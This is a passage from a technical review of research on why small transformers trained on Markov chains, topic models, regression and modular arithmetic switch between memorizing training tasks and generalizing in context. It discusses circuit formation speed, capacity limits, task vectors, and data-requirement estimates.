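By 2024, researchers had two main explanations for why training on more tasks moves a network from memorizing to a general strategy. One is that a network without the capacity to memorize more tasks has to find a rule that covers them all. He and colleagues explained their modular arithmetic results this way, and *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) suggests something similar for text. On larger datasets, the models in that study began to improve on new text only once they reached capacity, at around 100,000 samples. A model that can't store each sample separately may have to share information between samples.

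The other explanation is the speed at which circuits form. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) argued that memorizing and general circuits develop side by side, and that whichever forms first leaves little for the other to learn. Gibson and colleagues examined both explanations in transformers trained on Markov chains. In their networks, speed sets a lower threshold at about 94 chains, and capacity probably sets an upper one at about 7,000.

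### A race between copying and memorizing

Nguyen and Reddy used a simpler problem than Markov chains. Each of M items, which play the role of tasks, is a random list of 63 numbers with a fixed label, +1 or −1. The context lists 100 items with their labels, then repeats one without its label, and the network has to predict the missing label. The network can memorize the labels of all M items, or it can find the matching item in the context and copy its label. A one-layer transformer memorized when M was well below 10,000 and copied when M was well above it.

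To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy built a model with two separate parts whose outputs add up. A feedforward network sees only the unlabelled item, and an attention head looks for its match. Early in training, the head learns at a rate proportional to c(t)/L, where L is the context length and c(t) is the average probability that the feedforward network still gives to the wrong label. As the feedforward network memorizes the labels, c(t) falls and the head learns more slowly. The head forms only if

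t_head < 2 ∫₀^∞ c(t) dt

where t_head is the time it would need if the feedforward network memorized nothing. The right-hand side is in effect the time it takes to memorize M labels.

This condition distinguishes a threshold set by capacity from one set by speed. If the feedforward network can't memorize all the labels, c(t) never reaches zero, so the integral is infinite and the head always forms eventually. If the integral is finite, whether the head forms depends on speed. Nguyen and Reddy measured c(t) for between 500 and 50,000 items and found that the integral was always finite and grew roughly as M^0.7, so their network had enough capacity on both sides of the threshold.

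The model also predicts how the threshold depends on the context length L. The head's formation time is proportional to L, so the threshold should grow as L^(1/0.7), or about L^1.43. The measured exponent was 1.41. Small differences in the starting weights greatly affect the formation time, so networks close to the threshold should split into two groups. About 250 networks with different random seeds split this way, with some learning to copy early, others never learning, and few in between.

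Nguyen and Reddy note that capacity could still matter in other settings. The transition Lu and colleagues derived for linear attention involves no race, because they compute the model's best weights directly instead of following its training. With long contexts and plenty of training data, the gap between the model's errors on unseen and seen tasks is proportional to 1 − M/d when the number of training tasks M is smaller than the input dimension d, and zero when M is larger. The change probably comes at M = d because fewer tasks leave some directions uncovered, as in Gu and colleagues' experiments. The ideal memorizing predictor would need a number of tasks that grows exponentially with d to close the same gap.

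### Finding circuits by cutting connections

Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on between 8 and 1,024 ten-state chains, with sequences of 256 states and a million training steps. The networks used the same four strategies that Park and colleagues had found. To learn how the networks carried out these strategies, the researchers treated each network as a graph. Every layer reads the sum of the vectors that earlier layers added to the residual stream, so the researchers counted each of these vectors as a separate connection. They also counted the queries, keys and outputs of attention separately, which gives the graph 23 connections.

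Gibson and colleagues cut one connection at a time by replacing the vector it carried with the average vector over 512 sequences. This removes information specific to a sequence but keeps the typical signal. They measured a connection's importance by the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the cut. Connections above a fixed level of importance formed a draft circuit. They then cut all the other connections at once and checked whether adding or removing connections changed the predictions much.

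| Strategy | Circuit |
|---|---|
| Unigram counting | The first attention layer averages the states in the context, and the first feedforward layer turns the average into a prediction |
| Unigram memorizing | The first attention layer computes the same average, and both feedforward layers use it with the current state to recall a stored chain |
| Bigram counting | A statistical induction head matches the current state with earlier ones |
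| Bigram memorizing | The first layer encodes pairs of states, the second attention layer averages them, and the second feedforward layer decodes the average |

The induction head gave the same result as the textbook version but worked slightly differently. Its second layer compared vectors that the first feedforward layer had produced from pairs of states, whereas the textbook version works directly on the states and their copies.

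The researchers traced the two counting circuits in a network trained on 1,024 chains and the two memorizing circuits in one trained on 32. In networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, the bigram memorizing circuit performed poorly on its own, and restoring other connections improved performance only gradually. The table's simple description is therefore most reliable for networks trained on few chains.

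### How the memorizing circuit works

The bigram memorizing circuit has three steps:

1. The first attention layer copies the previous state to each position, and the first feedforward layer turns the two states there into a vector, λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).
2. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole context. The average is the task vector, φ.
3. The second feedforward layer combines φ with the current state and outputs the probabilities for the next state.

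In symbols, after n states,

φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), and prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

where ψ stands for the decoding in the last step.

The feedforward layer in the first step is essential, because attention alone can only add a vector for the previous state to a vector for the current one. Averaging these sums loses the information about which states were paired. For example, in both A B A B A and A A B B A, the four transitions start from A twice and B twice, and end at A twice and B twice, so the averages are identical. But if a feedforward unit outputs 1 when the two states are equal and 0 otherwise, its average is 0 for the first sequence and 1/2 for the second.

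That unit would be enough for the two-state example at the start, in which one stored chain stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2. Over a long sequence, the unit's average is close to one of these numbers. If the average is near 0.2 and the current state is A, the decoder should give A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8. The same principle applies to ten-state chains, but they need a richer summary.

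### Moving a task vector to another sequence

Gibson and colleagues tested this account by moving task vectors between sequences. They ran a network on a sequence from one chain, saved the output of the second attention layer at every position, and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another chain. When the second sequence was in state 3, the network predicted what usually follows state 3 in the first chain. The inserted vectors determined which chain the network based its predictions on, but the current state still came from the second sequence.

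This worked with 64 and 128 chains, where the circuit was less clean, so the task vector seems to keep its role even when other connections matter more. It also worked for unigram memorizing when the researchers moved the output of the first attention layer. Yan and colleagues got a similar result in six-layer networks by replacing combinations of task vectors.

The vector also gained information about the chain during training. Identifying one of M equally likely chains takes log₂ M bits, for example 5 bits for 32 chains. Gibson and colleagues estimated how many bits the vector carried after 128 states, and the number rose towards this maximum. The estimate assumes that task vectors from the same chain have a Gaussian distribution. They left out the results for 64 chains, where the estimate fell late in training. They think this fall is probably an artefact of the method.

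A vector that identifies the chain could record how often each transition occurred and leave the identification to the decoder, or it could already represent which stored chains are likely. Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to read each kind of information from the network's vectors. For comparison, they built vectors designed to hold only one kind and measured how much of the other could be read from them. The network's vectors contained more information about the chain's identity than vectors designed to hold transition frequencies, provided M was not too large for the network's width. They never contained more information about the frequencies than vectors designed to hold the identity. The network therefore seems to do much of the identification before the decoder.

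### The lower threshold at about 94 chains

Gibson and colleagues looked for the number of chains at which a network starts to form an induction head after the unigram counting stage, instead of switching to unigram memorizing. They counted the head as formed if, at any time in the first 10,000 steps, more than 45% of the second layer's attention fell on positions just after earlier occurrences of the current state. The threshold was about 94 chains, not far from the 64 that Park and colleagues had found at step 839.

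Memorizing takes longer with more chains, while the induction head takes about the same time to form whatever M is. Gibson and colleagues explain why the difference in speed decides the outcome with a simple model, in which the network mixes the predictions of two circuits:

prediction = g · P_a + (1 − g) · P_b

The weight g is between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it along with the circuits. It rises whenever circuit a gives the actual next state a higher probability than circuit b does. It also controls how fast the circuits learn, because the gradient for circuit a is proportional to g and the gradient for circuit b is proportional to 1 − g. If a small early lead raises g from 0.5 to 0.9, circuit b learns at about a fifth of its previous rate, other things being equal, while circuit a learns almost twice as fast. When g adjusts faster than the circuits develop, the circuit with the early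 lead takes over, even if the other would eventually have been better.

A race of this kind should have few intermediate outcomes. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different random seeds on 94 chains. Some formed an induction head early, and others still had none after 50,000 steps. The threshold also varied between networks, so 94 is a typical value and a different run may switch at a somewhat different number. To show how sharp the transition is, the researchers aligned 16 networks at their individual thresholds.

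Two interventions changed the speed of one circuit at a time:

| Intervention | Effect on training | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the gradient for previous-state attention to a tenth | Delays the induction head | Rises about twofold |
| Give a feedforward layer the identity of the chain | Speeds up memorizing | Rises about tenfold |

Neither intervention had much effect on the other circuit. With few chains, slowing previous-state attention did not delay memorizing, and with many chains, supplying the identity did not delay the induction head. The slowed networks were trained ten times as long, so the threshold didn't rise merely because training stopped too early.

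Reducing the gradient gives better evidence for a race than supplying the chain's identity does. Even an ideal unigram memorizer's loss rises with M, because state frequencies can't distinguish many chains in a short sequence, and it eventually exceeds the loss of bigram counting. A threshold could therefore appear without a race, because the strategy with the lower loss changes. But reducing a gradient changes neither the architecture nor the loss of any strategy, and it still moved the threshold. Supplying the chain's identity speeds up memorizing, but it also lets a memorizing network predict well from the first few states of a sequence, so part of the tenfold rise may come from making memorizing a better solution. The twofold rise is small for a tenfold reduction in the gradient, but that reduction applied to only one of the induction head's two parts and probably delayed the whole head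 by less than a factor of ten.

### Why generalization is transient between the thresholds

Above the lower threshold, the networks generalized for a time, then returned to memorizing because it predicts the training chains better. Park and colleagues had found this transient generalization, and Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern at moderate task counts across several kinds of task.

In Nguyen and Reddy's problem, memorizing has no such advantage, because copying a label already gives the right answer. After the attention head formed in their model, memorizing continued very slowly because little loss remained to drive it. The head faded only when Nguyen and Reddy penalized large weights more strongly in the head than in the feedforward network. As the model relied more on stored labels, a strong head no longer reduced the loss enough to outweigh its penalty. Generalization can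 therefore be transient either because memorizing predicts the training tasks better, as with Markov chains, or because it predicts them equally well with a smaller penalty.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes an explanation in which training always moves the model towards the memorizing solution, without two competing circuits. Early on, the model has learned only the simplest terms of that solution, which happen to approximate the general one. In this account, good performance on unseen tasks is a form of underfitting that disappears as the model learns the finer terms. The paper uses the same idea to explain the effect of task count that Raventós and colleagues found in linear regression.

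This account may describe how a network's outputs change, but it doesn't by itself explain the circuits in the Markov chain networks. Bigram counting and bigram memorizing use the second attention layer very differently. The threshold also moved when Gibson and colleagues slowed down one part of the induction head, which is easier to explain if the general strategy has its own circuit.

Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that generalization in their topic model must end as the training data grow, unless a limit on the model's parameters or the length of training prevents memorizing. The upper threshold that Gibson and colleagues propose would be due to a limit on parameters.

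### Estimating the upper threshold

Above the upper threshold, a network would keep counting transitions no matter how long it trained. Nobody can observe this directly, because the loss keeps falling slowly, and a network that hasn't memorized by the end of a run might still do so later. Gibson and colleagues therefore estimated the threshold by extrapolation, in two ways.

They first measured the delay between the appearance of the induction head and the moment when the training loss fell below that of ideal bigram counting. The delay grew faster and faster with M, and the researchers fitted it with a curve whose main term is

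delay ∝ 1 / (M* − M)^γ

The best fit had M* ≈ 7,000 and γ ≈ 2. With these values, the main term is four times as large at 3,500 chains as with very few chains, a hundred times as large at 6,300, and infinite at 7,000.

The other estimate is based on the number of memorized chains. Gibson and colleagues considered a chain memorized if the network's loss on it was at least 0.001 nats lower than bigram counting's. They chose this margin because networks with nothing to memorize, trained on an unlimited supply of chains, typically differed from ideal counting by about that much. The share of memorized chains rose along an S-shaped curve during training, and they fitted a curve to estimate where it would level off. The networks could memorize the whole set when it had up to about 256 chains. Beyond that, the final share fell in a straight line that would reach zero at about 5,000 chains.

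The two estimates are reasonably close, and together they make a limit of several thousand chains plausible for this network. They are much weaker evidence for an exact threshold. The delay at each task count was the median of only four random seeds, and a higher threshold with a larger exponent can often fit such data almost as well. The count of memorized chains depends on two extrapolations, one to the end of training and one to larger M. Both methods also used the same kind of network, so their agreement is little evidence of whether wider or deeper networks have such a threshold.

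The straight line in the second estimate also implies that a network given more chains eventually memorizes fewer of them in total, because the memorized share reaches zero at 5,000 chains. Limited storage alone can't explain this. If a network could store a fixed number of chains, the share it stores would fall in proportion to 1/M and never reach zero. The induction head may remove most of the benefit of partial memorizing, or the chains may interfere with one another when stored together. If the true curve flattens out beyond the measured range, some chains would always remain memorized and there would be no sharp upper threshold by this measure. Gibson and colleagues call the threshold's existence a hypothesis and say that limited capacity is its likely cause.

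### What limits the memorizing circuit

A rough count of the network's weights supports a limit in this range. With vectors of 64 numbers, the network has about 91,000 weights, including about 33,000 in the second feedforward layer. Each ten-state chain has 90 free probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000, nearly seven for every weight in the network. The 256 chains at which complete memorization ends have about 23,000 probabilities, fewer than the weights in the second feedforward layer. The comparison is approximate because one weight can hold more or less information than one probability, and a network can beat bigram counting without storing a chain exactly.

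To find out which part of the circuit sets the limit, Gibson and colleagues built a smaller model that contains only the memorizing circuit and can't form an induction head. It receives each pair of neighbouring states directly, encodes it with one feedforward network, averages the results into a task vector and decodes that vector with a second feedforward network. They then looked for the largest M at which this model still had a lower training loss than bigram counting.

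Adding a hidden layer to the encoder barely changed this limit. The limit grew roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions in the task vector, up to about 100 dimensions. It also depended heavily on the decoder, reaching the thousands with two hidden layers but only about a tenth of that with one. It is thus fairly easy to summarize which chain the context comes from, but hard to turn that summary into the right row of the right transition matrix.

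The small model helps explain why there is a limit, but it doesn't reproduce the full transformer's limit of 7,000. The full transformer's second feedforward layer has only one hidden layer, and a small model with a decoder of that depth reached its limit at around 100 chains. The full network may make up some of the difference because its first feedforward layer also processes the current state before the decoder receives it. The small model's thresholds are therefore most useful for comparing designs.

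Work on linear regression also suggests that feedforward layers store the tasks. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained three-layer transformers on a small fixed set of regression tasks until the models had generalized and then begun to memorize. They calculated the Fisher information, which measures how much a network's outputs change when its weights change in a given direction. They then kept only the directions in one layer that most affected the outputs.

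In the second feedforward layer, this made predictions better on unseen tasks and worse on the training tasks. It recovered about half of the ability on unseen tasks that the network had lost since its best point in training. The same operation on the preceding attention layer made both kinds of prediction worse. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the memorized tasks lie in directions of the feedforward weights that affect the outputs less, on average. Memorizing also doesn't completely erase the general solution, since removing part of one layer brings some of it back without further training.

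### A memorizing circuit that can also generalize

The three steps of encoding, averaging and decoding can implement bigram counting without a stored set of chains or an induction head. Suppose the encoder gives every possible pair of states its own coordinate. With S states, the task vector then has S² dimensions, and each entry records how often one transition occurred. To predict the next state, the decoder selects the entries for transitions out of the current state and rescales them to sum to one.

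The small model learned a solution of this kind. With ten states, a task vector of about 100 dimensions or more, and a very large number of chains, its losses on seen and unseen chains both approached that of ideal bigram counting. It needed both the large task vector and the many chains. When there were few chains, the model memorized them even if its task vector had room for every transition frequency, so having room for a general solution isn't enough to make a network use one.

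Gibson and colleagues confirmed this in the full transformer by forcing its second attention layer to weight all positions equally, which makes an induction head impossible. All four strategies, including bigram counting, still appeared when the network's vectors had about S² dimensions. An induction head can do the same job with much narrower vectors because it looks up only the transitions from the current state, instead of holding the whole table at once. This may be why ordinary networks with 64-dimensional vectors use an induction head when there are ten states.

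Attention patterns alone therefore can't always identify the strategy. In the networks that Park and colleagues studied, whose vectors also had 64 numbers, evenly spread attention in the second layer was a sign of memorizing. In a network wide enough to hold all the transition frequencies, a general strategy could produce the same pattern, and only a test on unseen chains would show which strategy the network uses.

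## How much training data each strategy needs (2026)

Gibson and colleagues generated new sequences at every training step, so their networks never ran short of data. Cagnetta and Christensen gave transformers a fixed set of training documents and calculated how large the set must be for each strategy to help.

In their topic model, a task is a topic, meaning a probability distribution over S words drawn from the flat Dirichlet distribution. There are M topics. To generate a document, pick one of them at random and draw L words from it independently. The training corpus has R such documents. This is a mixture of Markov chains in which every row of a chain's matrix is the same, so unigram and bigram counting no longer differ. The two ideal predictors are the memorizing one and the add-one rule, which here counts single words and after t words gives word j the probability

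(cⱼ + 1) / (t + S)

where cⱼ is the number of times word j has occurred.

### The cost of learning M topics

A corpus determines each unknown probability with an error that shrinks as 1/√R. The number of values it can tell apart therefore grows as √R, and the information it holds about that probability grows as ½ log R. One more document adds about 1/(2R) nats. The topics have M(S − 1) free probabilities between them, so a new document adds about M(S − 1)/(2R) nats of information about the topics. An ideal learner's extra loss on that document, compared with a predictor that already knows the topics, is exactly this amount. Per word, it is

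excess loss ≈ M(S − 1) / (2RL)

A shorter argument gives the same result. Each topic has about RL/M training words, and the add-one rule has an error of about (S − 1)/(2t) after t words. Substituting RL/M for t gives the formula. So memorizing a topic uses the same kind of counting as the general strategy, but over the training corpus instead of the context.

The excess becomes small only when RL is well above MS. No learner with the same corpus can do better than the ideal one, averaged over random draws of the topics. Each document also needs several words, because one-word documents reveal only the average of the topics. With S = 32, three words per document are enough for up to 32 topics, and five are enough for up to 528.

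### The cost of learning to count

The add-one rule doesn't depend on the training topics, but a network still has to learn it. Cagnetta and Christensen consider a learner that multiplies the word counts by a matrix, adds a constant for each word and rescales the result to sum to one. The correct matrix leaves the counts unchanged. A learner without this matrix built in must fit about S² numbers, which adds about S²/(2RL) nats per word to its loss.

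Let G be the average gain of the add-one rule over uniform guessing. Learning the rule is worthwhile once its cost is below G, which requires

R > S² / (2LG)

The number of topics does not appear in this condition. Memorization begins at about MS/L documents, so the general strategy comes first if M is well above S/(2G).

The two estimates are for different learners. The memorizing estimate is for an ideal learner that knows the topics come from a flat Dirichlet distribution and would therefore use the add-one rule before seeing any documents. The other estimate is for a learner that has to discover the rule. Cagnetta and Christensen don't prove that transformers learn it in this way, so support for that estimate comes mainly from their experiments.

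### A case with 32 words and 512 topics

Take S = 32, M = 512 and L = 128. To find G, start with the prediction after one word. The add-one rule gives that word a probability of 2/33 and every other word 1/33. The expected loss is log 33 − (2/33) log 2 ≈ 3.454 nats, compared with log 32 ≈ 3.466 for uniform guessing, a gain of only 0.011. After t words, the expected loss is

log(t + S) − [S / (t + S)] · Σₙ P(n) · (n + 1) · log(n + 1)

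where P(n) is the probability that a given word has occurred n times. Under the flat prior, all possible sets of counts are equally likely, so P(n) is the share of them in which that word has a count of n. The gain rises to about 0.32 nats by the end of the document, and its average over the 128 predictions is G ≈ 0.232. A predictor that knew the topic from the start would gain 0.407.

| Scale | Formula | Value |
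|---|---|---|
| Documents needed for the general strategy | S²/(2LG) | 17 |
| Documents at which memorizing sets in | MS/L | 128 |
| Topics needed for the general strategy to come first | S/(2G) | 69 |

With only 16 topics, memorizing would begin at four documents, before the add-one rule was worth learning. Mixtures of 16 topics also couldn't approximate the rule, because they cover only a small part of the possible distributions over 32 words. With 512 topics, the window for the general strategy runs from about 17 to 128 documents. Doubling M doubles the upper end but doesn't change the lower end.

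The required number of topics also depends on document length. In documents much shorter than S, few words repeat, so counting words helps little and the required number is about 2.6S²/L. In very long documents with a 32-word vocabulary, it falls to about 39.

These values are order-of-magnitude estimates. At 128 documents, the formula for memorizing still gives an excess of 0.48 nats, more than the 0.407-nat difference between uniform guessing and knowing the topic. On average, those documents cover only 113 of the 512 topics.

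By a rough calculation, memorizing would overtake counting at about 490 documents. Over a whole document, the add-one rule loses about 22 nats because it estimates the topic from scratch, while a predictor that has stored the topics loses only about log 512 ≈ 6 nats because it has to identify only the right one. The difference is 16 nats, or 0.126 per word, and the excess loss from imperfectly learned topics falls to that level at about 490 documents.

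### Tests on transformers

Cagnetta and Christensen trained transformers with one attention layer, one feedforward layer and no information about word positions. They chose the width, learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the corpus separately for each combination of S, M, L and R. They tested the transformers on new documents from the training topics and on documents from 16 unseen topics, averaging four runs for each result.

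On the training topics, the loss curves for different values of S and M fell onto a single curve when plotted against RL/(MS). At large values of this ratio, the excess loss shrank in proportion to 1/R, as it does for the ideal learner. Documents of 128, 256 and 512 words also gave matching curves.

The loss on unseen topics first fell at a corpus size that did not depend on M. Curves for different S, M and L lined up when the researchers rescaled the number of training words by S²/G, without fitting any constants. The loss then rose steeply at around MS/L documents, as the networks began to memorize.

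The rise appeared when the researchers tested each network at the training step with the lowest loss on the training topics. At that scale, it disappeared when they instead chose the step with the lowest loss on unseen topics. Networks trained on a large corpus therefore still passed through a general stage, but had left it by the time they predicted the training topics best.

The number of samples the transformers needed grew only in proportion to M, whereas it grows as M² for older spectral methods, which recover topics from how often words occur together.

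### Whether the general strategy must disappear

Cagnetta and Christensen claim that memorization must eventually replace the general strategy. This follows from the memorizing predictor's lower loss on the training topics. A network that can represent that predictor must eventually learn it if it trains well enough on enough data, and adding topics only delays the switch.

This seems to conflict with the upper threshold that Gibson and colleagues estimated at about 7,000 chains. But they calculate that memorizing would have the lower loss at any number of chains if memory were unlimited. They suggest that a real network's limits could give memorizing the higher loss when there are many chains.

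Gibson and colleagues kept the width at 64 as they increased the number of chains, whereas Cagnetta and Christensen allowed widths of up to 512 and selected larger widths as M grew. The 512 topics in the worked example have 15,872 free probabilities, while even the smallest network in their experiments had about 50,000 weights. A network that can grow with M will always memorize given enough data, but one of fixed size may lack the capacity to do so, however much data it gets.

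Limited capacity alone may not keep a network's strategy purely general, though. A network that could store only a tenth of the topics might still lower its loss by recognizing those and using counting for the rest. Training networks of a fixed, small width on more and more topics, with unlimited documents, would test this.

Wurgaft and colleagues pointed out that the general strategy could also last because the two predictors become alike when M is large. In the same topic model, described as drawing balls from urns, they found that the training time before memorizing took over grew faster than linearly with M. The general rule's loss from having to learn the urn behind each document gives a rough idea of when the predictors become alike. With 8 kinds of ball and 128 draws, this loss is about 9 nats, so memorizing offers little advantage at around 10,000 urns. With 32 kinds of ball and the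 same number of draws, that point comes only at several billion urns.

Cagnetta and Christensen also assume that all topics are equally common. If one topic supplies a share w of the documents, it has about wRL training words, so memorizing it takes well over S/(wL) documents in total. A network could so memorize common topics long before rare ones. The networks that Yan and colleagues trained on common and rare chains did use both strategies at once.

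### When 256 tasks are enough to prevent memorizing

The number of tasks is also an incomplete guide to when memorizing begins. In linear regression, *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* derives the order of learning for kernel regression, a method that combines fixed features of the input. As the training data grow, the method learns polynomials of higher and higher degree. It first predicts with the average training task. It then learns a term of degree three,

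(Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ) · x_query

which approximates the general solution. This takes about L²d²/2 training contexts, where d is the number of dimensions and L here counts the examples in a context. As in the topic model, the number of tasks does not enter.

The terms that produce memorization come later. They depend on finer statistics of the training tasks, such as skewness (how lopsided their distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). These terms vanish for the Gaussian distribution that the tasks come from, but not for a small random sample, so the method learns the sample's peculiarities. On this account, a larger M helps because a larger sample looks more like the full distribution.

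The paper tests this with 12-layer transformers, each trained on 256 tasks in eight dimensions. When the tasks were an ordinary Gaussian sample, adjusted to have zero mean and equal spread in every direction, the transformer approached the general solution and then memorized the tasks. With a symmetric set of tasks and the kurtosis term reduced to 30%, the transformer began memorizing later. With the term removed, it kept the general solution until training ended.

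In three dimensions, a network with fixed random features learned the general solution from only four tasks, arranged like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and had not memorized them after a billion samples. The theory still predicts memorization with unlimited data, so this result supports Cagnetta and Christensen's argument in principle. In practice, the delay before memorization can be longer than any training run, and it depends on how the tasks are arranged as well as how many there are.

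### The objection to "memorizing"

Cagnetta and Christensen call a predictor that stores topics rather than documents "specialised". They reject the word "memorizing" because they regard the predictor's success on new documents from the same topics as a form of generalization within the training distribution.

The objection is right that the networks did more than store documents, since their loss on new documents from the training topics approached the ideal value. But the predictor does store a fixed list of tasks, and when the question is how models handle unseen tasks, "memorizing strategy" refers to its failure on tasks outside that list.

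When the corpus is small, storing a document's word counts is hard to distinguish from storing an estimate of its topic. Among 128 documents from 512 topics, about 100 would be the only example of their topic, and for these, storing one is nearly the same as storing the other. The distinction becomes clear only when most topics have many documents.

### What changes for Markov chains and modular arithmetic

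A Markov chain has S(S − 1) free probabilities instead of S − 1, so RL should need to be well above MS² to memorize M chains. The general strategy would be bigram counting, so G would have to be recalculated. Fitting a separate matrix for each current state would take S³ numbers, but a network that reuses one matrix for all states would need only S².

Gibson and colleagues trained their networks on far more data than these strategies require. For 7,000 ten-state chains and sequences of 256 states, MS(S − 1)/L is about 2,500 sequences. Their networks processed that many in 20 steps and trained for a million. A shortage of data therefore can't explain why the general strategy lasted so long. The speed at which circuits form and the network's capacity are better explanations, and the topic theory includes neither.

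Modular arithmetic fits the theory even less well. A coefficient pair is two whole numbers, so more data don't keep refining an estimate of it, and the excess loss need not shrink as 1/R. The general method isn't a simple function of word counts either. Its parameter count would be a poor measure of how hard it is to learn, since He and colleagues' networks barely learned at all without specially constructed batches.

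Memorizing also has a much smaller advantage here than in the topic model. An ideal general predictor has to identify one of all 841 coefficient pairs, while a memorizing one has to identify one of M. Memorizing therefore lowers the total loss over a sequence by log(841/M) nats, which is 1.2 for 256 tasks and 0.5 for 512, compared with about 16 in the topic model with 512 topics. This may help explain why He and colleagues' six-layer network could still solve unseen tasks at the end of training with 512 tasks, although the memorizing predictor was slightly better on the training data.
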